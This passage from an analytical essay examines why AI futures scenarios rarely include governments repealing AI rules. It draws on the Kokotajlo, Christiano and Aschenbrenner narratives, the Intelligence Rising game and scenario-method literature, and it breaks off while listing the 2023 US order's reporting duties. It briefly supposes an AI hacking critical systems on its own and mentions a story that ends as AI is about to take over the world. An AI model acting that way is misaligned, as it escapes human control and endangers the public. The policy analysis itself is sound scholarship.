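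He also doubts that an accident would lead to tighter rules. Precautions are expensive, and governments may not pay for them until they get a clear warning. But if engineers are good at dealing with small failures, a medium-sized one may never happen, and the first failure that frightens everybody could be impossible to recover from.

### When the government takes over

Aschenbrenner expects accidents and near misses to have a much larger effect. His story is about *superintelligence*, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans, and the government effort to build it, which he calls The Project.

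- In 2023, leading AI companies make voluntary commitments to the White House, and AGI becomes a subject for Senate hearings and world leaders.
- Around 2025 or 2026, AI systems outperform people with PhDs at raw problem-solving.
- Around 2026 or 2027, officials become frightened. AI may have helped a novice to make a biological weapon, or hacked critical systems on its own, and the discovery of Chinese spies in American labs may add to the shock.
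- Between late 2026 and 2028, the leading labs "voluntarily" merge into a national effort. Congress provides trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure location.
- By 2030, The Project has built superintelligence.

The relationship need not be outright nationalisation. Aschenbrenner compares it to the one between the Defense Department and contractors such as Boeing.

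Ordinary regulation plays almost no part in his scenario. He says people who propose licences and safety standards seem to be making a "category error". He thinks regulation might suit slow AI development, but he expects a year in which the situation changes every week and doubts a bureaucracy could keep up. He gives three main reasons for putting the government in charge: private companies can't keep secrets from a determined foreign intelligence service, no chief executive should command the world's most powerful weapon, and competing labs won't slow down for safety unless someone coordinates them.

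He thinks a safety treaty is "fanciful", at least during the race. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to cut their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so a side that cheated by building a few more would gain little. With superintelligence, a lead of a few months might decide everything, so the temptation to cheat would be enormous. He expects a deal only after it is clear that the United States will win. Its rivals would then accept safety rules in return for a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference.

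Whether a government takeover counts as tighter regulation depends on which part of The Project one looks at. Whoever runs The Project has "to build AGI, and to build it fast", which is not what most people mean by stricter AI regulation.

Researchers undergo severe vetting and constant monitoring, and they lose some of their freedom to leave. These security measures count as tightening, whatever the motive, because they are binding duties that the state enforces.

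The money does not count, because a government can spend trillions on an industry without regulating it.

A change in who is in charge can give a government more control over AI while placing fewer limits on the people building it. This would be true of a country where a general builds the most advanced AI and nobody outside his chain of command can stop him, compared with one where a private company builds it and an independent inspector can stop the company. Aschenbrenner wants some checks, including Senate confirmation for the senior officials. He does not say what would happen to existing safety rules, such as the duty in President Biden's order to report safety tests to the government, once the developers work for that government.

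He also calls for a "broad deregulatory agenda" to build data centres and power stations quickly enough, with exemptions from environmental review, faster permits for power lines and federal authority to override the regulation of electricity companies. These changes would count as rollbacks if they happened in the story and the rules were about AI, but they are recommendations about energy and planning law, so they don't change the score. They do show that deregulating to speed up AI was a familiar idea in June 2024.

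Regulation may loosen once more at the end of the story. "Once the initial peril has passed", private companies develop civilian uses of superintelligence, much as Boeing built airliners after building bombers. This would be a rollback by narrowing if The Project had banned private civilian work during the emergency, but Aschenbrenner doesn't describe such a ban. The score would stay at 4 either way, because the government keeps the military uses for itself and enforces safety norms.

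The 0–4 scale works poorly for the takeover. The United States already had export controls on chips in 2024, so its score starts at 4 and cannot rise. Scoring the storylines twice helps, once counting every binding rule and once counting only the rules meant to prevent harm from AI.

| Storyline | Every binding rule | Only rules against harm |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, governments in general | Rises, then falls through erosion | Rises, then falls through erosion |
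| Kokotajlo, United States | Rises | No path given |
| Kokotajlo, countries with propaganda rules | Rises | Rises |
| Aschenbrenner, United States | Stays at 4, with far wider controls | No path given |
| Aschenbrenner, international agreements | Stagnates, may rise once the US is winning | Stagnates, may rise once the US is winning |

Neither American storyline remains in the second column, because the growing regulation of AI in both is driven mostly by rivalry with China. This makes them weaker evidence that authors expected safety rules to accumulate. It also makes a reversal easier to imagine, since a government that controls AI to win a race may drop the controls if it decides they are slowing it down.

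Critics doubted the takeover from the start. *Three Notes on 'Situational Awareness'*, an essay written soon after the series came out, called it implausible that the government would respond decisively at the right moment. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blogger's check of the predictions as of May 2026, found that the labs had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions and democracies had not formed a coordinated coalition. Export controls had loosened. The verdict is provisional because some of Aschenbrenner's predictions are for 2027 and 2028.

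### Elections that change nothing

American AI policy changed direction in 2025 after a change of president. Of the three authors, Christiano mentions no parties or presidents. Kokotajlo's story refers in passing to "Harris' election" in 2024, so the Democrats keep the White House and the president who takes office in January 2025 has no reason to undo her predecessor's work. Aschenbrenner writes that the country will need the government to take over "regardless of the Administration".

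Kokotajlo's guess was reasonable in August 2021, when Harris was vice-president, and he used it only to date a remark about political campaigns. Aschenbrenner, writing five months before an election, argued that the danger will be so obvious that any president would respond in the same way. His main precedent is the Covid pandemic. In late February 2020, hardly anyone in authority took the virus seriously, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending worth more than 10% of GDP.

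Aschenbrenner uses the Covid response as a precedent, and it is a good example of how fast a frightened government can move. But he leaves out that governments also lifted the restrictions, at different times in different states and often amid bitter political argument. If his story had followed the whole precedent, the government would have imposed emergency controls on AI in 2027 and then fought over when to end them.

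### What one person's story can show

A story by one author shows that its author could imagine a particular path and found it coherent enough to write down. Kokotajlo told Collier that this is much of the value of writing one for him. A writer who has to supply every step sometimes finds that an outlandish idea makes sense, or that a sensible-sounding one has a flaw.

According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), people in Silicon Valley had talked for years about a Manhattan Project for superintelligence before Aschenbrenner's series brought the idea into the mainstream. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has since formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". Its support makes the idea more politically important, but is only weak evidence that the government will carry it out.

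These narratives are a poor guide to how likely their authors thought each path was. Aschenbrenner calls his the "single most likely scenario" but also says he has almost certainly got important parts wrong. Both statements can be true, because a story can be unlikely and still be more likely than any other story of the same length. A story with eight steps, each with an 80% chance of happening given the earlier ones, has about a 17% chance of coming true. Kokotajlo similarly says of his own work that a complete story is "way less likely to be true" than a few specific claims.

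The absence of a reversal is even harder to interpret. Suppose Kokotajlo had thought there was a 20% chance each year that some major government would repeal an important rule on AI. "No repeal" would have been the better guess every year, so a writer who always picks the likeliest next step would never include one, even though the chance of at least one repeal over five years would have been about 67%. Kokotajlo didn't follow the method that mechanically, and he admits he had to make a lot of things up. But the example shows why his story shouldn't be read as a forecast that rules would survive.

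The three narratives also don't represent three independent opinions. Kokotajlo names Christiano's stories as a model for his own, Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner both worked at OpenAI, and all three authors are mainly interested in whether people will keep control of very powerful AI. Someone who expects that question to be settled within a decade has little reason to write about the repeal of a reporting requirement, though a trade lawyer or a former congressional aide might well have done so.

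Kokotajlo challenged anyone who would later criticise his story with hindsight to produce an equally detailed and more accurate one that they had written themselves in 2021. That standard is demanding for technology but fairly easy to meet for regulation, since he gave the subject only a few sentences.

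## Role-play games, expert panels and writing contests

When one person writes a scenario, that person decides whether its governments keep their promises. When several people create a scenario together, one player can sign a treaty and another can break it, so a reversal can happen without anyone planning it.

For each exercise, it helps to know whether the rules allowed a rollback, whether a participant chose one, and whether the published report recorded it. Players may have the power to repeal a law but never use it, or they may repeal one in a session that nobody writes up.

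### How Intelligence Rising works

In the game *Intelligence Rising*, players act as governments and technology companies competing to build very advanced AI. The designers began in 2017 with an unstructured version, and *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes lessons from more than 30 sessions. Players took roles such as president, general, company boss or campaigner. A game had four to eight turns, each covering one or two years, and players could try anything they could think of and had time for. The facilitator decided the result of each action, sometimes using random numbers.

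The designers asked players to be realistic but not too cautious. As a rule of thumb, one action in ten should be something the player thinks has a 10% chance of happening. Unlike an author who always writes the most likely next step, players who follow this rule should produce unlikely events about as often as they expect them in real life.

Avin and colleagues list what players tried, including regulating AI, taxing or breaking up technology companies, lobbying and spying. They also mention international agreements. The lists include no repeal or withdrawal from an agreement, but they are only examples, so this is weak evidence that no player tried either.

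From 2019 the game became more structured, with four teams: the United States, China, and two companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe the later version, in which a turn goes roughly like this:

1. The teams negotiate with one another.
2. Each team writes down up to two policy actions in its own words and divides its research capacity among AI projects. It can keep either decision secret from the other teams.
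3. The facilitator works out the results of all the actions together, using dice and each team's budget and its scores for soft, military and cyber power.
4. After every second turn, which is every four years in the game, a dice roll decides the US presidential election. The facilitator takes account of circumstances such as unemployment and foreign interference.

The race ends with radically transformative AI, the designers' term for systems that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A final dice roll usually determines whether the system is safe.

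Because the policy actions are open-ended, a government team could repeal a law or leave a treaty by writing that down as one of its two actions for the turn. The facilitator might also make the repeal pass a test, as when the US team tries to nationalise a company and has to overcome opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. Presumably a facilitator would require a similar test to repeal a statute but let a president revoke an executive order without one.

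In an optional procedure for treaties, the facilitator secretly asks each signatory whether it will comply or try to cheat. Cheating is harder if the teams put a lot of effort into verification. So the rules permit reversals, and the designers expected some agreements to fail.

### What happened in 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues cover 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 4 to 20 players, though five conference games had 20 to 60. At least 39 included people who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to.

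In the role-play games, companies nearly always raced one another, and governments mostly acted only after problems appeared. Global stability typically fell from 7 out of 10 at the start to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. No team delayed releasing radically transformative AI because of immediate safety concerns, although facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Good endings almost always required rivals to coordinate.

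The facilitators also report several patterns in which governance weakened.

| What happened in some games | Classification |
|---|---|
| A Republican replaced a Democrat as president, the US team broke with its earlier strategy, and other states could no longer rely on its agreements | Rollback, if the US left an agreement it had made |
| Teams signed a treaty to slow AI or develop it jointly, and at least one secretly cheated | Erosion, because the treaty remained on paper |
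| Agreements fell apart near the end, followed by cyberattacks or fighting | Rollback, if a party abandoned its commitments openly |
| The US team offered companies a favourable regulatory environment in return for cooperation | Rollback if it loosened existing rules, stagnation if it only held back new ones |
| Governments acted strongly on AI safety early on, then turned to other goals | Erosion, if enforcement faded |

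None of these descriptions is precise enough to score year by year. All five count as falls under the rule for doubtful wording, but the second is the clearest.

The first pattern is the most relevant to 2025. None of the scenario sets and narratives discussed above includes a change of president that disrupts American AI policy. In the game, a dice roll determines who wins the election, but the players decide what the new president does. In the turn after a change of party, players often broke with the previous strategy. Swings from Democrat to Republican were "usually very disruptive to trust and agreements". The paper appeared in October 2024, a month before the election that returned Donald Trump to office.

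Regular elections make this much more likely. Suppose a game starts with a Democrat in the White House and has two elections, and each party has an even chance of winning each one. On average, three in four such games will include at least one switch from a Democrat to a Republican. The designers had to think of including elections, but they didn't have to foresee any particular broken promise.

Still, the paper doesn't describe a team repealing a named law or revoking a named order. That may be partly because there was little to repeal. Only five of the 43 games definitely took place after President Biden signed his executive order. In most of the others, the agreements a new president could break were mainly ones the players had made.

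The last pattern in the table led the facilitators to warn, before 2025, that real governments' political commitment to AI safety could weaken. Governments had paid much more attention to AI risk since ChatGPT came out, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote that "this may not continue indefinitely". After a firm start, governments might become complacent, give the subject less money and attention, and return to it only after an accident.

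### How far to trust the game

Avin and colleagues cite experiments by Green, Graefe and Armstrong in which people tried to predict the decisions made in real conflicts. Experts and novices both did badly when they only imagined themselves in the other side's position. Groups that acted out the roles together were much more accurate. This is some reason to give more weight to a game in which an agreement breaks down than to a single author's story in which one holds, at least where the outcome depends on how several parties react to one another.

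The evidence from *Intelligence Rising* is much less systematic than the evidence from those experiments. Three facilitators, who also helped design the game and wrote the paper, each listed the patterns they remembered, then worked together to sort the patterns into groups. They had filled in a documentation form for only 17 of the 43 games. The paper calls defections "common" and elections "usually" disruptive, but gives no counts.

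Facilitators probably remember dramatic events, such as a broken treaty that led to a war, better than quiet ones, such as a government no longer asking companies for safety reports. The game has running totals for stability, budgets and several kinds of power, but apparently none for how strict the rules are. Quiet deregulation could therefore have been more common than the paper suggests.

In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", based on research into how to govern the most advanced AI. Individual policies might have been easier to find in the games that used it, but the paper leaves those games out.

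The choice of players could bias the results in either direction. Many came from circles worried about AI risk, and about half the games took place in the UK. If such players expect Republican presidents to harm international cooperation, they will probably play them that way, and the pattern will partly reflect the players' own beliefs. The facilitators noticed that even American players found it hard to switch between playing presidents of different parties, and that they portrayed new Republican presidents in very different ways.

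On the other hand, people who worry about AI risk should be unusually keen to make and keep safety agreements. They often cheated anyway, which suggests that the pressure to defect was strong, at least in the game.

### Scenarios built with expert panels

*Work/Technology 2050* (2019), by the Millennium Project, an international futures think tank, contains three scenarios of how AI and other technologies could change employment. More than 300 experts first suggested what the scenarios should cover. The project then wrote drafts of about ten pages each, and over 450 futurists and other specialists reviewed them through "Real-Time Delphi" questionnaires, online surveys in which experts can see each other's answers and revise their own.

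This arrangement gives participants much less control over events than a game does. A reviewer could recommend adding the repeal of a law, but the project's writers decided what went into the story. The Millennium Project counts 30 later national workshops in 29 countries, where participants received the scenarios as a starting point and proposed strategies for dealing with them. They could also recommend a repeal, but they could not play the government and carry it out.

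Five further panels rated the strategies for effectiveness and feasibility. The Millennium Project lists the five most effective actions in each of five fields, and none of the 25 is to repeal a rule. The actions for governments include setting up an agency to forecast technology, training politicians before they take office and introducing a worldwide system for sharing resources by 2050. Another action is for scientists and lawyers to work out legal frameworks and treaties on liability for dangerous technology.

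This is unsurprising for a study that set out to find things to do about unemployment, and it is weak evidence of whether the panels expected existing laws to survive. The scenarios were also drafted when governments had hardly any AI rules to repeal. A draft, The Millennium Project's *Three Alternative Scenarios of Work/Technology 2050* (2016), is dated June 2016, almost three years before the OECD adopted its AI principles.

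In the first scenario, "It's Complicated", wide income gaps lead to unrest that topples several governments in the 2020s. A new government might well scrap its predecessor's laws, but the next sentence is about how slowly some regions adopted automation. By 2050, giant corporations have often grown too powerful for governments to control. That could be erosion if the companies had once obeyed rules on AI, or stagnation if no such rules ever existed.

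### A contest with a compulsory happy ending

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, ran a contest in 2022 for hopeful accounts of a world with AGI. According to *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* (2022), the contest drew 144 entries, from which 20 finalists were chosen. The organiser Anna Yelizarova said there that it aimed to show futures "that are not dystopian", to give people something to work towards.

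The Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* fixed much of the ending in its ground rules. Entries had to describe a world in 2045 where AGI has existed for at least five years. In that world, the US, the EU and China have maintained a steady but uneasy balance of power, there have been no major wars or other global catastrophes, and the future looks bright. Entrants also had to supply a timeline with at least two events for every year from 2022.

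In principle, this format is well suited to finding reversals in regulation. Yearly entries make it hard to miss a law being repealed and later restored. The rules also don't specify how much regulation there must be in 2045, so an entrant could have written that a president revoked an AI law in 2025, an accident happened in 2029 and a stricter law passed in 2031.

The contest rules did exclude a reversal that ends in disaster. AGI had to arrive by 2040 and the world had to be in good shape in 2045, so any rollback had to be harmless or its damage had to be repaired in time. Entrants had two events a year to describe, and might well have preferred to use them for the steps that lead to the happy ending.

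Even a writer who expects reversals will include fewer of them under these conditions. Suppose she thinks that 60% of futures include a major rollback of AI rules, and that things turn out well in 20% of those futures and 50% of the rest. Then 12% of all futures include a rollback and end well, while 20% end well without one. If the contest requires a future that ends well, the chance that hers includes a rollback drops from 60% to 37.5%.

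At least one winner did not find the required ending likely. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast about the winning entries, that winner said it was "extremely contrived" for AGI to develop as fast as in the story and for people to handle it well enough to survive. Such a timeline is evidence of what a writer could fit between a fixed beginning and ending.

Some entries changed the political order so much that it is hard to say what happened to the old rules. In Core Central, which won joint second place, a single central AGI system governs the world, which the Future of Life Institute says eventually takes the world "beyond" nation states. *Here are the finalists from FLI’s $100K Worldbuilding Contest* describes one entry in which people chosen by lot govern and another, from a Kenyan team, in which "digital nations" replace today's political divisions.

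If countries disappear, their AI laws either pass to a new authority or lapse. If they lapse, every national score falls to zero, even though nobody intended to deregulate and the new authority may be far stricter. Scoring each jurisdiction separately is misleading here, so such a timeline needs a note on who took over the old duties.

### Permitted, chosen and reported

The table lists the three findings for each exercise separately. *Work/Technology 2050* and the contest appear only as evidence about method, so their storylines have no scores.

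| Exercise | Did the rules permit rollback? | Did a participant choose it? | Does the published account record it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Intelligence Rising*, early version | Yes, players could try anything | Unknown | No |
| *Intelligence Rising*, 2020–2024 | Yes, through open-ended actions and secret defection | Yes for broken agreements, unknown for repealed laws | Yes, as recurring patterns without counts |
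| *Work/Technology 2050* | Nothing ruled it out, but the project's writers controlled the story | Not scored | None among the 25 top-rated actions |
| Worldbuilding contest | Yes, if the world was in good shape by 2045 | Not scored | Not scored |

A reversal that somebody imagined can still go unpublished. The contest had eight winners, or one entry in eighteen. The losing entries could include more reversals than the winning ones, since judges looking for hopeful worlds may have preferred smoother histories. They could equally include fewer, if the judges thought setbacks made a story more believable.

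*Scenario Forecasting Workshop* describes a workshop where participants wrote their own AI scenarios. Although 23 filled in the feedback survey, only six agreed to share their scenarios, so it is unknown how many of the others imagined a government reversing a policy.

Participants in such exercises are also partly self-selected. dw2 (2022) calls the contest's ground rules "attractive" in *A year-by-year timeline to 2045*, an account of his own entry. Writers who found the rules absurd would mostly have stayed away, and some of them might have had the gloomiest views about whether laws last.

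Some people, including Lara Mani, contributed to both the game and the contest. Shahar Avin worked on *Intelligence Rising* at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), and researchers from the centre were on the Core Central team, according to CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022).

The groups that played *Intelligence Rising* came mainly from AI and insurance companies, think tanks, charities, universities and training courses. The named client types include no government departments or legislatures, so probably few players drafted or repealed rules for a living.

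## Why scenario methods tend to leave reversals out

Players in *Intelligence Rising* often broke agreements, but the UK scenario set and the three individual narratives contain no repeal of a named AI rule. Many of the people involved had similar interests and worked in the same years, so their methods may explain some of the difference. Most evidence on how methods shape scenarios comes from other subjects, such as climate and national security, so it can only suggest what happened with AI.

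### How often scenarios contain breaks in trend

*The Future Shocks* (van Notten, Sleegers and van Asselt, 2005) compared how 22 scenario studies treated discontinuities, or breaks in trend. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), a review of 52 works on scenario planning, summarises the results. Eleven of the 22 studies contained no discontinuities. Of the eleven that contained them, seven aimed to explore possible futures and raise awareness, and four aimed to show where people could influence the future. Ten of these eleven used intuitive methods, such as group discussion, and one followed a formal procedure. None of the studies based on computer models contained a discontinuity.

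The summary doesn't include the number of intuitive studies among the 22, so we can't conclude from it that intuitive methods produce more surprises. If there were 20, we would expect a proportion of ten out of eleven even if the method made no difference.

In his doctoral thesis, *Writing on the Wall* (2005), Van Notten concluded that scenario writers don't routinely consider discontinuity. He thought organisations needed a "culture of curiosity" about the future, and that commissioning a study was not enough.

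A study that includes some breaks in trend will still leave most of them out. Suppose half of all studies include such breaks, and each of those includes three chosen at random from thirty candidates. Any particular break then has a 5% chance of appearing in a given study.

But the AI scenarios contain many breaks, so a general reluctance to imagine them is a poor explanation for the missing reversals. AI investment crashes in one of the UK scenarios, the US government takes over the leading labs in Aschenbrenner's story, and Kokotajlo stopped writing his scenario at the point where AI was about to take over the world. A new president revoking a predecessor's order is routine politics compared with Van Notten's own examples of discontinuity, which include the collapse of communism and the wars in the former Yugoslavia.

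### Axes from weak to strong

Most scenario practitioners use some version of the axis method. They list the forces that might shape the future, choose the two that seem most important and most uncertain, and draw them as crossing axes. Each of the four corners becomes a scenario. If one axis runs from weak to strong governance, each scenario specifies how much regulation there is, but not how it reached that level. As the sixteen-path example showed, the same end point can have very different histories.

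Many AI scenario planners don't include governance among their axes. Convergence Analysis describes scenarios by the economist Antonin Korinek that differ only in how soon AGI arrives, and scenarios by the AI company Anthropic that differ in how hard it is to make AI safe.

A scenario built on axes can still include a history, such as a weak-governance scenario in which parliament repealed its AI law in 2027. Teams also have some freedom in how they treat the axes. Van 't Klooster and van Asselt attended more than 20 meetings of a scenario project at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research, according to the European Environment Agency. Some team members saw the axes as the backbone of the scenarios, while others saw them as scaffolding to take down once the stories were written.

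Scenarios probably leave reversals out because a reversal adds a step. An author who needs a world with weak rules can have governments fail to act, whereas a repeal requires someone to adopt the rules first.

A team could include reversals by making the durability of rules one of its two axes. If the other axis were strictness, one of the four scenarios would have strict rules that don't last, and whoever wrote it would have to explain what ended them.

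### How a consistency check can delete a repeal

General morphological analysis, the technique behind the UK set, uses more than two factors, so it produces far too many combinations to examine one by one. *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015) explains how analysts reduce the number. Its example is a model of how well Swedish rescue services could handle accidents with hazardous materials. The model has five factors, four with four possible values and one with three, which gives 768 combinations.

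As in the UK exercise, experts judge pairs of values instead of whole combinations, and the Swedish model has only 144 pairs. This saves more work in larger models, where a few hundred judgements are enough for 100,000 combinations. The drawback is that a single rejection can remove many combinations. In the Swedish model, rejecting one pair of values from two of the four-value factors removes 48.

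Ritchey lists three grounds for rejecting a pair of values. The values may contradict each other logically, their combination may be impossible or "highly improbable" given what experts know about the world, or the combination may be undesirable. In a later overview, *General Morphological Analysis* (2022), Ritchey adds that analysts should use the last ground with care and label it clearly.

Experts who have only seen AI rules accumulate might rate the combination of "strong rules in 2026" and "weak rules in 2030" as highly improbable, even though the two don't contradict each other. That rating alone would remove every rollback from the model.

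A rollback can also disappear without anyone rejecting it. Suppose a team working in 2023 chooses three factors with two values each: rules in 2026, rules in 2030, and how worried the public is about AI. There are eight combinations and twelve pairs. The experts reject three pairs, each for a sensible reason:

- strong rules in 2026 with low worry, because governments rarely pass demanding laws about something few voters care about
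- strong rules in 2030 with low worry, for the same reason
- weak rules in 2030 with high worry, because governments will have had plenty of time to act by then

| Rules in 2026 | Public worry | Rules in 2030 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Low | Weak | Kept (stagnation) |
| Weak | Low | Strong | Rejected |
| Weak | High | Weak | Rejected |
| Weak | High | Strong | Kept (tightening) |
| Strong | Low | Weak | Rejected |
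| Strong | Low | Strong | Rejected |
| Strong | High | Weak | Rejected |
| Strong | High | Strong | Kept (strong rules last) |

Regulation never reverses direction in any of the three surviving combinations. Moving from strong rules in 2026 to weak ones in 2030 would require a worried public to become unworried, but the team allowed only one level of worry for the whole period. This excluded the sequence even though nobody had objected to it.

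If the team records worry separately for 2026 and 2030, and the experts make the same three judgements about each date, six of the sixteen possible combinations remain. One of the six is a rollback, in which the public is worried in 2026 but has lost interest by 2030.

The experts could still mistakenly reject the combination "strong in 2026, weak in 2030" on the grounds that governments don't weaken rules while voters are worried. The model already includes that constraint through the link between worry and rules in 2030. Ritchey warns that adding a direct constraint on top of an indirect one can rule out combinations that are possible.

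I made up this example, and there is no sign that a check deleted a repeal from any of the AI scenarios. In the UK set, none of the five factors measured how strict a country's rules were, so the experts had no such pair to reject. The study by Kilian and colleagues had a factor for international governance, but it took only one value per scenario, so it could not show a reversal. According to Convergence Analysis, Kilian and colleagues surveyed experts about each factor and then picked four scenarios that best captured clusters in the forecasts. Even if the design had allowed reversals, one that few experts expected would probably have fallen outside those clusters.

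The consistency check is therefore mainly a risk for teams that improve their designs by adding dates. Postma and Liebl argue in *How to improve scenario analysis as a strategic management tool?* (2005) that the usual scenario method excludes surprising or paradoxical developments as inconsistent. The European Environment Agency summarises their remedies, which include deliberately adding some seemingly paradoxical elements to test whether the objections to them are valid.

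### Years in which rules accumulated

A simpler explanation is that scenario writers extended what they saw around them. According to the European Environment Agency, a US commission on national security examined 20 scenario studies in 1999 and found that they all tended to extrapolate current concerns. In its own main report, the commission warned of large terrorist attacks on the United States, so it was possible to avoid this habit.

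Before 2025, a common concern in AI policy was that rules would come too late or not at all. The survey by Kieslich and colleagues reflects this concern. After writing their stories, respondents suggested ways to reduce the harm and rated the draft AI Act's transparency duty. This design presents law only as a possible remedy, so respondents had no particular reason to think about losing a law.

The games are evidence against this explanation. People who played *Intelligence Rising* between 2020 and 2024 had seen the same rules accumulate, yet reversals still happened in their games. The game's regular elections meant someone had to decide what a new president would do, a prompt that most authors lacked. Living through years of growing regulation apparently doesn't stop people from imagining a reversal once they have a reason to consider it.

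That comparison has a weakness, since the players mostly broke agreements they had made during the game. Breaking a treaty signed half an hour earlier is easier to imagine than a real government dismantling an agency.

### What sponsors want

Public bodies usually commission scenarios because they have decisions to make. The European Environment Agency suggests that public-sector scenarios may need to be more closely connected to recommended decisions than business scenarios are. It also cites Hodgkinson and Wright, who found that managers may reject scenarios containing threats they can do nothing about.

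Political pressure may also lead analysts to leave reversals out. In *Excluded futures*, Raskin and Swart (2020) argue that global environmental assessments have a "continuity bias" towards futures that unfold gradually from present trends. They think one cause may be pressure on analysts to produce results that decision-makers find acceptable. The article does not test these claims, and it recommends wider use of a set of scenarios that Raskin helped to develop.

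British officials would have found an American repeal of AI rules an awkward subject in 2023. Readers could easily take a scenario in which a new president scraps those rules in January 2025 as a comment on a particular candidate, and the British government would have to work with whoever won. This is speculation, because no published document shows an official removing such a passage.

An author can also easily avoid the awkwardness by writing "a new administration" without naming the party. Officials could still make recommendations in a scenario that includes a repeal, such as advising the government to put important duties in statute, agree notice periods with allies, or keep its own staff able to test AI systems.

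Sponsors' influence also can't explain why narratives written by individuals leave out reversals. Kokotajlo was free to name a politician, and did, yet no government in his story repeals an AI rule. He used no scenario axes or consistency check, so those methods can't explain the omission in his story either.

His story and the UK set are both mainly about technology and how people use it, with very little space for rules. A few sentences on regulation are enough to mention that a law exists, but hardly enough to show it being passed, enforced and repealed. I think this lack of attention explains more of the missing reversals than any of the formal methods does, although the methods add to the problem in the official sets.

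### How climate researchers separate out policy

Climate researchers face the same problem that led GO-Science to its policy-off design, and they go further by writing policies down as separate assumptions.

Their framework combines three things:

- reference pathways for how societies and economies develop, with no climate policy specified
- pathways for the concentration of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere
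- *shared climate policy assumptions*, which cover the goals and instruments of climate policy and the obstacles it faces

One purpose of the framework in *A new scenario framework for climate change research* (Ebi, Hallegatte and colleagues, 2014) is to find out how far policies can avoid and reduce risks. The policy assumptions come from a companion paper with the same main title, by Kriegler, Edmonds and colleagues (2014). They point out that every climate policy scenario needs assumptions about policy, and that sharing these assumptions helps research teams compare their results. They also want the shared set to be broad.

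An AI version could start with one reference world, including AI capabilities and chip supply. The team would then run that world three times: once with an American duty to report safety tests until 2030, once with no such duty, and once with a duty that begins in 2024 and ends in 2025. The difference between the first and third runs would be the effect of the repeal. The UK set can't isolate such an effect because several factors change at once between scenarios.

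This arrangement also gives other governments' policies a clear place. Convergence Analysis notes that a circumstance fixed for one actor may be something another can change. British officials could therefore hold their own policy constant and vary Washington's.

Kriegler and colleagues describe policy assumptions in terms of goals, instruments and obstacles, but a team could fill in all three without saying when a policy starts or ends. For example, a team could list strong opposition to a carbon tax as an obstacle, but it would still have to decide whether the opposition prevents the tax or gets it abolished five years later.

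Separating policy from the rest of the world also creates a difficulty, because it separates repeals from their causes. A recession or change of government is part of the reference world, but the repeal it leads to is a policy assumption. A team that freely combines reference worlds and policy assumptions could end up with a scenario in which a government scraps popular rules for no reason.

Six years after the climate framework appeared, Raskin and Swart still complained that mainstream assessments dealt almost entirely with gradual change, and their examples included work on the shared socio-economic pathways, the framework's reference pathways. They blamed politics and also the models, which analysts calibrate to past trends that unfolded slowly. Their complaint is about social collapse and deep transformation rather than repealed laws, but it suggests that separating out policy doesn't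 by itself make scenario writers more adventurous. For repeals, the climate framework's main advantage over the policy-off design is that it gives a team somewhere to record one.

### Whether a weak-governance scenario is good enough

Scenario writers can reasonably defend leaving reversals out, because they don't claim to predict anything and a set of four or five stories has to omit nearly everything that could happen. If planners have already prepared for a world with weak AI rules, perhaps it doesn't matter whether stronger rules were repealed or never existed.

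This defence holds for some purposes, as with the police force swamped by AI-assisted fraud. It even works for part of the British example, in which a plan depends on American safety reports. Testing the plan against a world where Washington never required the reports would reveal that dependence just as well as testing it against a repeal.

If the reports never exist, officials notice before anything depends on them. But if the reports arrive for a year or two and then stop, the plan looks sound at every review until then, and the officials may already have decided not to build their own testing team.

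A rollback also causes several problems that stagnation doesn't:

- **Stranded compliance work.** Companies have hired auditors and built reporting systems for a duty that no longer exists. The most conscientious ones lose the most, and they may wait longer before complying with the next rule.
- **Lost staff.** Specialists leave the regulator when their work ends, and many will have found better-paid jobs by the time a later government wants them back.
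- **Unmatched commitments.** An ally that tightened its own rules as part of a joint effort now has to choose between keeping them alone and explaining a retreat to its voters.
- **Unfinished business.** Someone has to decide what happens to open investigations and to the confidential test results that companies have already handed over.
- **Broken records.** A series of safety reports that stops after a year is of little use for spotting trends.

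These costs mean that a repeal can turn out worse than either a lasting rule or no rule at all. Suppose a government spends £10 million setting up an office to analyse safety reports, and the office produces benefits worth £4 million for each year that the reports keep coming. Over five years, the net benefit is £10 million if the rule lasts and zero if the government never adopts it. If the government repeals the rule after one year, the net loss is £6 million. Planners who test only strong and weak governance will assume the result lies between zero and £10 million.

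A rollback has one advantage over stagnation. The abandoned rule leaves behind a legal text, some trained people and some knowledge of what worked, so a later government could restore it faster than write a new one. A planner who has considered only stagnation will also miss this advantage.

A team without room for another full scenario can use a wildcard. Postma and Liebl suggest taking an unlikely future and asking what would have to happen to bring it about. For example, an American executive order could be repealed if a newly elected president signed an order revoking it.

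It is less certain that the extra wildcard would improve anyone's plans. The European Environment Agency found no study that had thoroughly examined organisations' past performance to test whether scenario planning leads to strategies that work across many futures. Some laboratory evidence supports a more modest benefit. In one of the psychologist Paul Schoemaker's experiments, people who had used scenarios gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities, which suggests they had become less overconfident.

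## What the United States reversed from 2025, and what it did not

The most important AI rule that President Donald Trump ended in January 2025 required some companies to send information to the government. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies building, or planning to build, "dual-use foundation models". The order defines these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons (Federal Register, 2023).

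The companies had to report on:

- their training plans, and how they protected the training from attackers
- who held the model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), and how the company guarded them
- the results of *red-team tests*, in which testers look for dangerous flaws, and what the company had done about them

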